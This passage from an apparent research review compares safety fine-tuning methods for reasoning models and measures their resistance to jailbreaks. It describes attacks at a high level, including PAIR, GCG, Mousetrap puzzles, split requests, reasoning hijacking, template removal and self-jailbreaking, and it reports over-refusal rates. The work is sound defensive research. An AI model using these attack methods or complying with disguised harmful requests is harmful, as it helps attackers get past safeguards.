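G_b and G_h are the teacher's average extra costs on harmless and harmful requests, and H is the extra cost that the instruction causes. ThinkSafe's data is closer to the student whenever the right-hand side is positive. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees this, but use perplexity as an indirect check instead of measuring these terms in real models.

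The result does not prove that a model trained on ThinkSafe will be safer or reason better. A model that receives no training has a divergence of zero and remains unsafe. A further bound covers the trained model's accuracy on harmless requests, which can change by at most

1 − α + √(δ/2),

where δ is the divergence between the training data's distribution and the trained model's. This is a weak guarantee, since a δ of only 0.02 allows accuracy to fall by 10 percentage points even if the filter accepts everything. The bound also applies to requests like those in SafeChain, which may have little in common with competition mathematics.

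One of the paper's experiments shows that keeping training responses close to the student's own isn't enough to improve safety. Lee and colleagues applied SafeChain's five-response filter to responses that Qwen3-8B wrote without the instruction to refuse. For the requests that remained, the training responses followed the student's own distribution of accepted responses, which is the theoretical ideal. Yet the four-part safety average (lower is better) rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%. The filter had mostly kept requests that the model already handled safely, so it had little to learn from them.

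This experiment omitted the instruction but also changed ThinkSafe's filter, which requires only one safe response per request. Omitting the instruction while still keeping any single safe response would test the instruction's effect more fairly.

### Exchanging data between model families

If the source of the training data matters, swapping data between two models of similar size should harm their reasoning. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill each write a dataset with the ThinkSafe instruction, then trained each model on the other's dataset.

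Training the R1-Distill model on data written by Qwen raised its safety average by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points for its own data, but its reasoning got worse. Training Qwen3-1.7B on R1-Distill's data lowered its reasoning accuracy by 22.6 points. Swapping data between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model also harmed both models' reasoning.

The R1-Distill model is the weaker reasoner, so Qwen3-1.7B may have learned worse reasoning as well as a different style. But this can't easily explain the whole loss, because Qwen3-1.7B ended at about 42%, well below the 53.8% that the R1-Distill model scored before safety training. The mismatch also seems to have disrupted Qwen's reasoning. The cause could simply be formatting, since the two model families mark the start of a trace differently.

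Training data from larger models in the same family had no consistent advantage over data the model wrote itself. For the smallest R1-Distill model, data from the 8-billion-parameter version improved both safety and reasoning, but the small model's own data gave a larger gain in reasoning per point of safety gained. That ratio is a doubtful way to choose a dataset, because a method can score well on it by barely improving safety.

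### Rewriting existing datasets

Xie and colleagues keep the content of an existing dataset and change its style. In their method, Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), the student model rewrites each training trace in its own words and then separately rephrases the answer. A filter rejects rewrites that exceed 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of carrying it out, and restores the original text. The student then trains on the original requests with the rewritten responses.

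The DGR experiments used full fine-tuning on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B, with the same settings for the original and rewritten data. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The safe-response average covers JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Training data | Reasoning | Safe responses, average | Safe responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, BeaverTails |
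|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48.8% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 39.9% |

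Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning accuracy for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT but little for STAR-1. The student had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so STAR-1's style may already have been close to the student's own. Rewriting DirectRefusal also weakened protection against disguised requests. On the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, it raised average reasoning accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1% but lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%.

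These results are the most direct evidence that changing the text can reduce the safety tax, since the requests and training settings stayed the same. They don't show that the text has to come from the student, because rewriting also adds variety to DirectRefusal, which uses one fixed sentence as its trace. Having a different model rewrite the same examples would show whether variety alone is enough.

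Xie and colleagues also varied how many of 600 DirectRefusal examples were rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. However, a model trained on 600 original examples in a separate experiment seems to have scored only 16.4%, so results may vary a lot between runs.

The losses might be smaller with a lower learning rate. The rate here was 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate that Wang and colleagues used for full training on STAR-1, where average reasoning accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. The reasoning tests also limited the trace and answer together to 5,000 tokens. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perhaps because many of its traces reached the token limit.

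The paper's adapter experiment is hard to interpret because the training run with the original DirectRefusal data may have failed. The resulting model scored exactly the same as the base model on all three safety tests, although Lee and colleagues' DirectRefusal adapters had clear effects on most models at the same learning rate. After training on the rewritten data, 98.7% of the model's responses were safe and its reasoning improved slightly.

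### When another model's data transfers

A dataset might also improve safety less when its style is unfamiliar to the model being trained. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two models on STAR-1 and measured their safety on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1. The 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's score rose by 0.39. IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture and was not distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained only 0.02. Granite started out safer but ended below the R1-Distill model, so it still had room to improve.

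The researchers suspected that STAR-1 suited the R1-Distill model because both derive from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Granite's pretraining data was different. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to STAR-1's least predictable tokens, and the R1-Distill model gave higher ones. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Familiar training data is not enough to make a model safer, because SafeChain also came from an R1-Distill model and left the smaller R1-Distill model's AttaQ score unchanged at 0.37. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.73 to 0.49, which is further evidence that SafeChain can make Qwen3 models less safe.

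The choice of teacher model also affects how safe the student becomes. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six chat models on policy-based traces written by seven reasoning models. Larger teachers responded more safely to the training requests, but their students weren't consistently safer. Some teachers did poorly even with students that shared their base model.

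Small teachers were especially harmful to large students. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after training on traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. A weak teacher's poor reasoning can therefore harm a student, whatever the teacher's style. These students were chat models learning to write traces for the first time, so the losses may differ in models that already reason.

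Pathmanathan and Huang also found that the trained models' unsafe responses tended to be closer to the original student's distribution than their safe responses were. Staying close to the original model can preserve its unsafe behavior as well as its abilities.

### Learning from fresh responses

The student writes ThinkSafe's responses before training, so they match the student less well as training changes it. On-policy methods avoid this by having the student write new responses throughout training. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two such methods on Qwen3-0.6B.

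In GRPO, the student generates eight responses to each request. The reward combines Llama-Guard-3's estimate of whether the response is safe with a check of its format, and training favours responses that score above the group's average. If all eight score the same, the comparison provides no training signal.

On-policy self-distillation gives feedback on every token. The student writes a response without any instruction, while a frozen copy of the model receives the instruction to refuse harmful requests. At each point in the response, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the frozen copy's.

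| Method on Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL loss | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The hours for both versions of ThinkSafe include the time spent generating data. The second version changes the loss on harmless responses to keep the student close to the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. This nearly closed the reasoning gap with the on-policy methods and gave the best average safety score, in less than a tenth of the time self-distillation took. The saving in time is the firmest result, because the comparison used one small model and the reasoning scores differed by only a point or two.

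Reinforcement learning did better in experiments by Jia and colleagues. They trained with a different algorithm, using requests from STAR-1 and a separate reward model, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1. The reasoning scores below are averages over their four benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | Base | STAR-1 fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | AirBench refusal rate | 26% | 59% | 66% |
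| | Reasoning accuracy | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AirBench refusal rate | 40% | 51% | 58% |
| | Reasoning accuracy | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning often harms reasoning, but STAR-1 did not lower the average reasoning score for either model. The safety gains from reinforcement learning should also be checked for over-refusal, which the study's benchmarks do not measure. STAR-1's requests are all harmful, so a model could earn high rewards by becoming too cautious.

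On-policy self-distillation may have a larger advantage when training updates all the weights. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared their version, OPSA, with ThinkSafe on five models, using SafeChain's requests and full fine-tuning for both. They report that OPSA balanced safety and reasoning better, with the largest gains on small models (8.85 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B). They argue that a fixed dataset causes part of the safety tax even if the student model wrote it.

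OPSA had another advantage in its instruction, which the researchers chose from 30 candidates by measuring how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe responses into safe ones. Models trained with more effective instructions became safer. The ThinkSafe baseline reproduced the original method, so some of OPSA's lead may come from a better instruction. Testing both methods with the same instruction would settle this.

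Fu, Yu and colleagues also found that the instruction changed the model's predictions most in the first ten tokens of a response. Ordinary fine-tuning gives those tokens no extra weight, whereas self-distillation concentrates on tokens where the student and the frozen copy disagree. Some of that disagreement is unrelated to safety. In *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the training signal, and 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. An instruction to refuse also changes a model's style, so even refusals it writes itself may not fully match how it normally writes.

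Liu and colleagues found a second weakness. Once the student has written a long unsafe passage, the frozen copy often can't steer the response back to safety, so its feedback there is unreliable. Their method limits response length and trains only on safety-related tokens, about 2% of all tokens. It roughly halves the computation needed to generate responses, and they report better safety and reasoning than with training on every token.

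Training on fresh responses can also work with very few prompts. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B with ESPG on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, using a temporary safety instruction that they removed for testing. ESPG tries random changes to the weights and keeps pulling the model back towards its starting weights. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved only one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. Without the pull, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 provided both the training rewards and the test labels, so the improvement needs checking with an independent judge.

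## How many examples, which prompts, and how much harmless data

Datasets for protecting reasoning models range from SafePath's 40 harmful requests to SafeChain's 40,000 examples, and the larger ones don't reliably work better. A thousand examples or fewer can make a model refuse most harmful requests. How well a dataset works depends on which harmful requests it contains and how many harmless ones it includes with them.

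### Varying the number of examples

To test the effect of dataset size, Zhang, Loye and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. They tested it on the same 50 AdvBench questions as in their main experiment, both unchanged and reworded by the persuasion and PAIR attacks. For every kind of trace they tried, 1,000 examples gave much lower attack success than 100, with slightly more over-refusal. With 1,000 examples, average attack success was between 4.0% and 7.3% for the improved, short and template traces, compared with 63.3% for the base model. Reasoning accuracy was stable at every size.

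The experiment may exaggerate the effect of dataset size, because larger datasets also get more training steps if the number of epochs stays the same. With batches of 48, 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones take about 23 steps per epoch, while 100 of each take about four. The harmless share of the data would also fall from 50% to 9%, which could explain the rise in over-refusal. The 1,000 safety examples also have limited variety, because they came from only 200 harmful questions disguised in different ways.

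The content of the examples can matter more than their number. In models with 32 billion parameters, average attack success was 3.3% after training on 1,000 improved traces, 5.3% after training on RealSafe-R1's 15,000 examples, and 19.3% after training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples. All the harmful requests behind the improved traces were disguised, which probably helped against the two attacks.

Wang and colleagues found that training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of a random 1,000 raised the average share of safe responses from 66.1% to 71.3% in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and from 67.1% to 70.6% in the 7-billion-parameter one. STAR-1's 1,000 examples brought the same models to 90.3% and 93.3%. Larger models trained on STAR-1 reached 94.6% to 96.1%. But the researchers didn't test a larger dataset of equally good examples, so these results don't show that STAR-1's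 benefits level off at 1,000 examples.

### Fifty examples during reasoning training

Yong and Bach used even less safety data, but added it at an earlier stage. They studied "self-jailbreaking", in which a model trained to reason about ordinary problems starts generating innocent explanations for harmful requests. They retrained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to make s1.1-7B, plus 50 random examples from STAR-1.

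| Attack success, by model and training data | StrongREJECT, plain | Adaptive attack | Rewording in the past tense | Attacker writes the opening of the response | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning data only | 80.2% | 85.4% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| Qwen, plus 50 examples | 4.9% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Llama, reasoning data only | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
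| Llama, plus 50 examples | 8.1% | 16.7% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 24.6% |

The 50 examples greatly reduced attack success on every test, and the Qwen model's scores on GPQA and MATH-500 did not fall. A Llama model trained on all of STAR-1 did only slightly better on WildJailbreak, at 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data should include disguised requests as well as plain ones.

This experiment was about preserving refusals the original chat models already had, but restoring them in a finished R1-Distill model could take more data. The evaluation also didn't measure over-refusal. About 37% of the Qwen model's safe responses still contained an attempt to justify complying, so the training had made the model less likely to act on those justifications but had not eliminated them.

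### Choosing examples by the refusal cliff

Another line of research found that some reasoning models recognise a harmful request and lean towards refusing it for most of the trace, then abruptly stop doing so just before the answer. The researchers called this drop a "refusal cliff" and used it to choose training examples, a method they named Cliff-as-a-Judge:

1. Train a small linear classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activations, how likely it is to refuse. The training data consists of refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
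2. Have the model reason about each request in the pool, and apply the classifier along the trace.
3. Record the highest refusal score during the reasoning, I, and the score at the end, I′.
4. Calculate the misalignment score, I − I′.
5. Fine-tune the model on the examples with the highest misalignment scores, up to a chosen number.

A request whose refusal score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 has a misalignment score of 0.7. A request that stays at 0.9 scores zero because the model already tends to refuse it. A request that stays at 0.1 also scores zero, so the method can miss a disguised request that the model never detects as harmful.

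The researchers chose 700 examples from a pool of 40,000 in WildJailbreak. They compared this subset with the full pool and with subsets chosen by two other methods, one that used keyword rules to find unsafe cases and one that used Llama-Guard. All the training runs updated every weight.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench attack success, 7B / 8B | WildJailbreak attack success, 7B / 8B | MMLU-Pro accuracy, 7B / 8B |
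|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (R1-Distill base models) | – | 31.2% / 32.0% | 38.0% / 19.0% | 45.4% / 42.7% |
| Full pool | 40,000 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 42.9% / 40.7% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.4% / 5.2% | 43.4% / 40.8% |
| Llama-Guard | 5,616 | 1.5% / 4.0% | 1.8% / 6.5% | 43.7% / 40.8% |
| Refusal cliff | 700 | 3.0% / 5.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 44.7% / 41.7% |

Training on the 700 examples gave most of the protection of the full pool and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less. However, more attacks succeeded, especially on WildJailbreak, where the success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model was 6.0%, compared with 1.0% for the full pool. Because the training prompts also came from WildJailbreak, that test provides little evidence of how well the models resist requests disguised in unfamiliar ways.

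It's hard to tell how much the selection method contributed, because the main comparison has no random set of 700 examples and the other selectors kept many more. Training lasted one epoch with a batch size of four, or about 175 steps for the 700 examples and 10,000 steps for the full pool, so the smaller loss of accuracy could come from less training. Comparing every selector at 700 examples, and including a random set of that size, would settle this.

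### Comparisons with random choice

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did include random sets of equal size, though they trained non-reasoning models. Their dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find features that are more common in safety data than in ordinary data. They repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. When they didn't divide by length, the method favoured long jailbreaks, and the trained model did better on jailbreaks but worse on plain harmful requests.

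The table averages six tests of harmful requests and five of over-refusal. TRIDENT-Edge, the source of LIS's harmful requests, contains no harmless examples.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1, unsafe | Llama 3.1, over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
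| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

LIS had the best overall balance, but random TRIDENT-Edge examples gave fewer unsafe responses. Much of LIS's advantage probably comes from its harmless half. Random subsets usually came close to the full datasets on safety. The clearest exception was WildJailbreak on Llama, where unsafe responses fell from 17.7% with a random subset to 10.8% with the full dataset.

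Prompt selection may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model gets no useful feedback from a prompt if all its responses earn the same reward. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training reasoning models was stable with prompts chosen by difficulty but never converged with randomly chosen ones.

### Why easy requests teach little

SafeChain's five-response filter favours requests that the model already handles safely. If each response is safe with probability p, and the responses are independent, a request passes with probability p⁵. That is 59% when p is 0.9 but 1% when p is 0.4. In a pool with equal numbers of both, about 98% of the requests that pass would be those with p = 0.9.

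This is a particular problem when a model trains on its own responses, because learning from text it would have written anyway barely changes it. As a simplified example, suppose a single number z inside the model controls the probability p of a safe response, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training on a safe response raises log p, whose slope with respect to z is 1 − p, so each accepted example pushes z up by an amount proportional to 1 − p.

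| Quantity | p = 0.9 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Push from each accepted example, 1 − p | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average push per request, one safe response required, p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Average push per request, five safe responses required, p⁵(1 − p) | 0.059 | 0.006 |

The harder request contributes more than twice as much as the easier one when the filter requires one safe response, but the easier request contributes almost ten times as much when the filter requires five. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B became no safer after training on its own responses that passed the five-response filter. ThinkSafe avoids this problem by instructing the model to refuse, which helps it write safe responses to requests it would otherwise get wrong.

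The calculation applies less directly to SafeChain, because a larger model wrote its responses. The filter measures how easy a request is for that larger model, and a student model could still learn from the request if it is harder for the student.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to find more useful requests. The model being trained responds 64 times to each disguised WildJailbreak request, and three judges vote on whether each response is harmful. A request is eligible only if some responses are harmful and others are not, so the model has both a failure to correct and a safe response to learn from. The method pairs each request with the same safe response in its hard and random training sets, so any difference between the trained models must come from the choice of requests.

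### Harmless examples are part of the dataset

A model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse anything that looks sensitive. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left their 100 harmless examples out of the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 82 of 150 harmless XSTest requests (54.7%). With those examples included, it refused between 6.7% and 12.0%, depending on the kind of trace.

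The harmless examples also made attacks somewhat more successful. Average attack success rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%, or from two or three successful attacks out of 150 to between six and eleven. Most developers would accept that trade, but the benefit is likely to be smaller on harmless requests from other sources, because the 100 training examples and the 150 test requests both came from XSTest.

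STAR-1's optional set of 915 harmless examples gives a more cautious estimate because it didn't come from XSTest. When Wang and colleagues added it, the average XSTest score, which gives half credit for a partial refusal, rose by 9.2 points, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. But the average share of unsafe responses also rose, from 6.0% to 9.7%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users ask. If a developer considers a wrongly refused request as bad as a harmful response, the harmless examples are worth adding as long as less than about 71% of the sensitive-looking requests are harmful (9.2 / (9.2 + 3.7) = 0.71). If the developer considers a harmful response ten times as bad, that limit falls to about 20%.

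Reinforcement learning needs harmless requests too. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes early runs that used only harmful requests. The reward quickly stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests. Adding harmless requests, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance.

Changing the wording of the safety examples can also reduce over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusal statements, reasons for refusing, or both, with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. Training on reasons alone led to the fewest false refusals at every dataset size.

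### When 1,000 examples are enough

The best evidence that 1,000 examples are enough comes from R1-Distill models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, tested on plain requests and on the persuasion and PAIR attacks. For 1,000 examples to be enough against PAIR, they need to include disguised requests. PAIR still succeeded 46% of the time against the 32-billion-parameter STAR-1 model. The training also has to be stronger than the adapter training that Lee and colleagues used on the 7-billion-parameter model.

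For other models, the right number is much less certain. Zhang, Loye and colleagues varied the number of examples only on the 7-billion-parameter model, and they trained Qwen3-14B only on a set of 1,000. Ri and colleagues found that training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples made GPT-OSS-20B less safe. The size comparisons on reasoning models also leave out attacks that search automatically for an effective string of text and attacks spread over a long conversation. Even PAIR had only three attempts per question, so a more persistent attacker might expose a difference between 1,000 examples and 2,000.

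## Whether the gains hold against unfamiliar attacks

Most of the results so far come from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which give every model the same prompts, but real attackers can invent new ways to disguise a request and keep trying until one works. Safety training works fairly well when attackers reword familiar kinds of harmful request, but it often fails when they hide the request in a puzzle, interfere with the model's reasoning or split the request into pieces.

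### Fixed, adaptive and scattered attacks

A fixed set of jailbreaks, such as WildJailbreak, takes little compute to run and makes models easy to compare, but nobody revises the prompts that fail to jailbreak a model.

Adaptive attacks such as PAIR use feedback from the target model. GCG uses the target's weights to search for a string of text that makes a harmful answer more likely. Success rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, so PAIR results with different attempt limits may not be comparable.

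Other attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long text and end with a question that only requires the model to combine them, so checking that question alone will not reveal the harm.

### RealSafe-R1 and SafeKey under four attacks

In *Reasoning Guard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that needs no training and inserts a safety reminder into the reasoning trace as the model writes it. They compared it with the released RealSafe-R1, SafeKey and SafePath models, using GCG, PAIR and two attacks designed for reasoning models. AutoRAN refines a prompt to steer the model's reasoning towards compliance, and Mousetrap hides the request in a cipher-like puzzle.

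In each pair below, the first number is for the reasoning trace and the second is for the final answer. For 50 AdvBench requests, the numbers are the share of traces or answers that GPT-4o scored 5 out of 5 for harm. For a small SORRY-Bench subset, they are the share that the benchmark's own judge classified as fulfilling the request. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

| Attack | AdvBench, base | AdvBench, RealSafe-R1 | AdvBench, SafeKey | SORRY-Bench, base | SORRY-Bench, RealSafe-R1 | SORRY-Bench, SafeKey |
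|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 32% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 43% / 86% | 2% / 2% | 11% / 23% |
| GCG | 58% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 59% | 2% / 5% | 14% / 18% |
| PAIR | 46% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 48% / 86% | 2% / 14% | 23% / 48% |
| AutoRAN | 8% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% | 18% / 70% | 0% / 16% | 16% / 55% |
| Mousetrap | 2% / 46% | 2% / 44% | 2% / 34% | 2% / 30% | 11% / 55% | 0% / 64% |

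On AdvBench, both safety-tuned models resisted every attack except Mousetrap. Mousetrap worked almost as well on RealSafe-R1 as on the base model, except at 8 billion parameters, where only 2% of answers were harmful. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, about 50% were. SafeKey made models more vulnerable to Mousetrap, raising the rate of harmful answers from 74% to 80% at 8 billion parameters and from 68% to 90% at 14 billion.

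The Mousetrap attack rarely produced a harmful trace, even when the answer was harmful, so a monitor that checks only traces would miss most of these failures. SafePath had a similar problem even without an attack. On plain AdvBench requests, none of the 8-billion-parameter version's traces received the highest harm score, but 40% of its answers did, up from 22% for the base model.

The SORRY-Bench results are much worse, partly because the two tests define harm differently. Counting only answers that get the highest harm score can miss many that partly help the attacker. When AutoRAN attacked the 14-billion-parameter SafeKey model on AdvBench, 4% of answers scored 5, the maximum, compared with 14% for the base model. But the average harm score was only slightly lower, at 3.02 compared with 3.32.

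RealSafe-R1 was more robust than SafeKey, but at 7 billion parameters it fully answered only 34% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 72% for SafeKey and 96% for the base model.

The zeros for GCG and PAIR may also overstate its robustness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues generated attack prompts "for each model", but it is unclear whether that includes each safety-tuned version. If they reused prompts developed against the base model, they did not adapt the attacks to the defence.

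### Requests in scattered pieces

Fu and colleagues hid each of 100 AdvBench requests in a text in four ways. The first version contained the complete request. The others split it into two complementary pieces, three pieces that each depended on the one before, or four pieces with a missing link that the model had to infer. They tested STAR-1 and SafePath on the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The table gives their safety scores converted into rates of harmful responses.

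| How the request appears | Base model | STAR-1 | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 28.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two pieces | 71.0% | 44.0% | 22.0% |
| Three linked pieces | 73.7% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Four pieces and a missing link | 52.5% | 43.0% | 15.0% |

Both methods still helped on split requests, but a perfect score on complete requests did not guarantee one here. Most of the loss appeared once the model had to combine two pieces, and requiring further inference made little difference.

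A response counted as harmful in these rates only if it fully achieved the harmful aim, so a model that misunderstood the pieces counted as safe even if it didn't refuse. This may be why the base model looked safest on the hardest of the three split versions. General caution may also explain part of SafePath's lead, since both safety-tuned models refused many harmless requests in this study, though not in Lee and colleagues' tests.

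Larger models also have this weakness. Across 15 of them, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the harmful-response rate in texts of 64,000 tokens averaged 5% for complete requests and 55% to 60% for split ones. At that length, GPT-OSS-20B correctly worked out every harmless objective split into four pieces but carried out 60% of the harmful ones, so difficulty in combining the pieces can't explain the gap.

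At the same length, GPT-OSS-120B avoided fully harmful responses to 12% of split requests with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort. Long reasoning seems to help more with split requests than with plain ones, where a brief check was usually enough, because the model first has to work out what the request is.

### Surface cues for refusal

A model can also pass familiar tests by learning the wrong cues. In a safety dataset, the harmful requests usually appear inside the same chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the response begins. Words such as "exploit" may appear mostly in requests that the model is trained to refuse. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn to refuse based on the template or these words, because these cues are easier to learn than the purpose of a request.

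To test the first cue, they removed the template and left the request unchanged. In the table below, the first two columns of results are averages across three sets of harmful requests: WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT reworded by PAIR and a persuasion attack, and real user requests from WildChat. The adaptive column is an average across GCG, PAIR and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once. The last column is an average across three sets of harmless requests and counts partial refusals. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

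| Training | Harmful responses, with template | Harmful responses, without template | Adaptive attack success | Harmless requests not fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.6% | 54.8% | – | 1.7% |
| STAR-1 | 9.3% | 24.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 3.3% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 69.0% |
| DeShortcut-Align, fine-tuning | 13.9% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 33.7% |
| DeShortcut-Align, reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 31.0% |

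Without the template, the rate of harmful responses more than doubled for STAR-1 and almost quadrupled for RealSafe-R1, while the base model's rate barely changed. Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't remove the template, but anyone running an open-weight model can.

To test the second cue, Liu and colleagues paired 150 harmful WildJailbreak requests with harmless ones that used the same sensitive words. A model trained with ordinary GRPO defended against 98.7% of the harmful requests but failed to fully answer 94.7% of the harmless ones. DeShortcut-Align reduced that failure rate to 32.7% with almost the same defence rate, but it had an advantage because its training data included harmless requests written by the same procedure as those in the test.

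The fine-tuned version of DeShortcut-Align starts from STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests. It masks one word at a time to find the words that most affect the probability of refusal. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing those words, which adds 627 examples. An extra loss trains the model to give the same safe response when it can't attend to the template. Without that loss, removing the template raised harmful responses by 14.4 points instead of 3.6.

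Adding harmless examples to the training data helped more than carefully choosing the words they were built around. Ordinary fine-tuning left 48.7% of harmless requests without a full answer. Adding harmless requests built around random words lowered this to 35.3%, and using selected words instead lowered it to 28.0%. The selected words also led to fewer harmful responses than the random ones.

A model that depends less on the template isn't necessarily safer. Even without the template, RealSafe-R1 gave fewer harmful responses than the fine-tuned DeShortcut-Align model, though it also refused far more harmless requests. The reinforcement learning version of DeShortcut-Align did better than the models trained on the two existing datasets on every measure in the table, but it was trained on different requests with a different method, so its lead is weak evidence about which dataset is best.

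The fix also works less well on some models. On Qwen3-1.7B, it halved the average increase in harmful responses when the template is absent, from 23.8 to 11.9 points over three training seeds, but that increase is still large.

### Training a model to check answers

SInternal trains a model to judge its own answers rather than to refuse. The model writes eight answers to each request, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes judgments of selected safe and unsafe ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared SInternal with STAR-1 and SafeChain on six tests. The table averages attack success over R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

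| Test | Type of request | Base | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Plain | 45.4% | 34.2% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | StrongREJECT requests disguised by an attack model | 48.3% | 39.5% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| WildJailbreak | Disguised | 49.6% | 44.0% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Fortress | Disguised, about security and public safety | 47.6% | 47.1% | 29.2% | 20.1% |
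| Trotter | Multi-step puzzles, from the Mousetrap project | 38.5% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| H-CoT | Text that hijacks the model's reasoning | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 92.0% |

SInternal transferred better than STAR-1 on all five tests other than StrongREJECT, for each of the three models. It did so without refusing more, fully answering an average of 93.2% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 86.0% for STAR-1 and 94.1% for the base model. Extra training steps and familiar prompts may explain part of its lead.

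The H-CoT attack worked against nearly every model. Its average success rate was still 55% when reinforcement learning followed SInternal, compared with 91% when the same training followed STAR-1.

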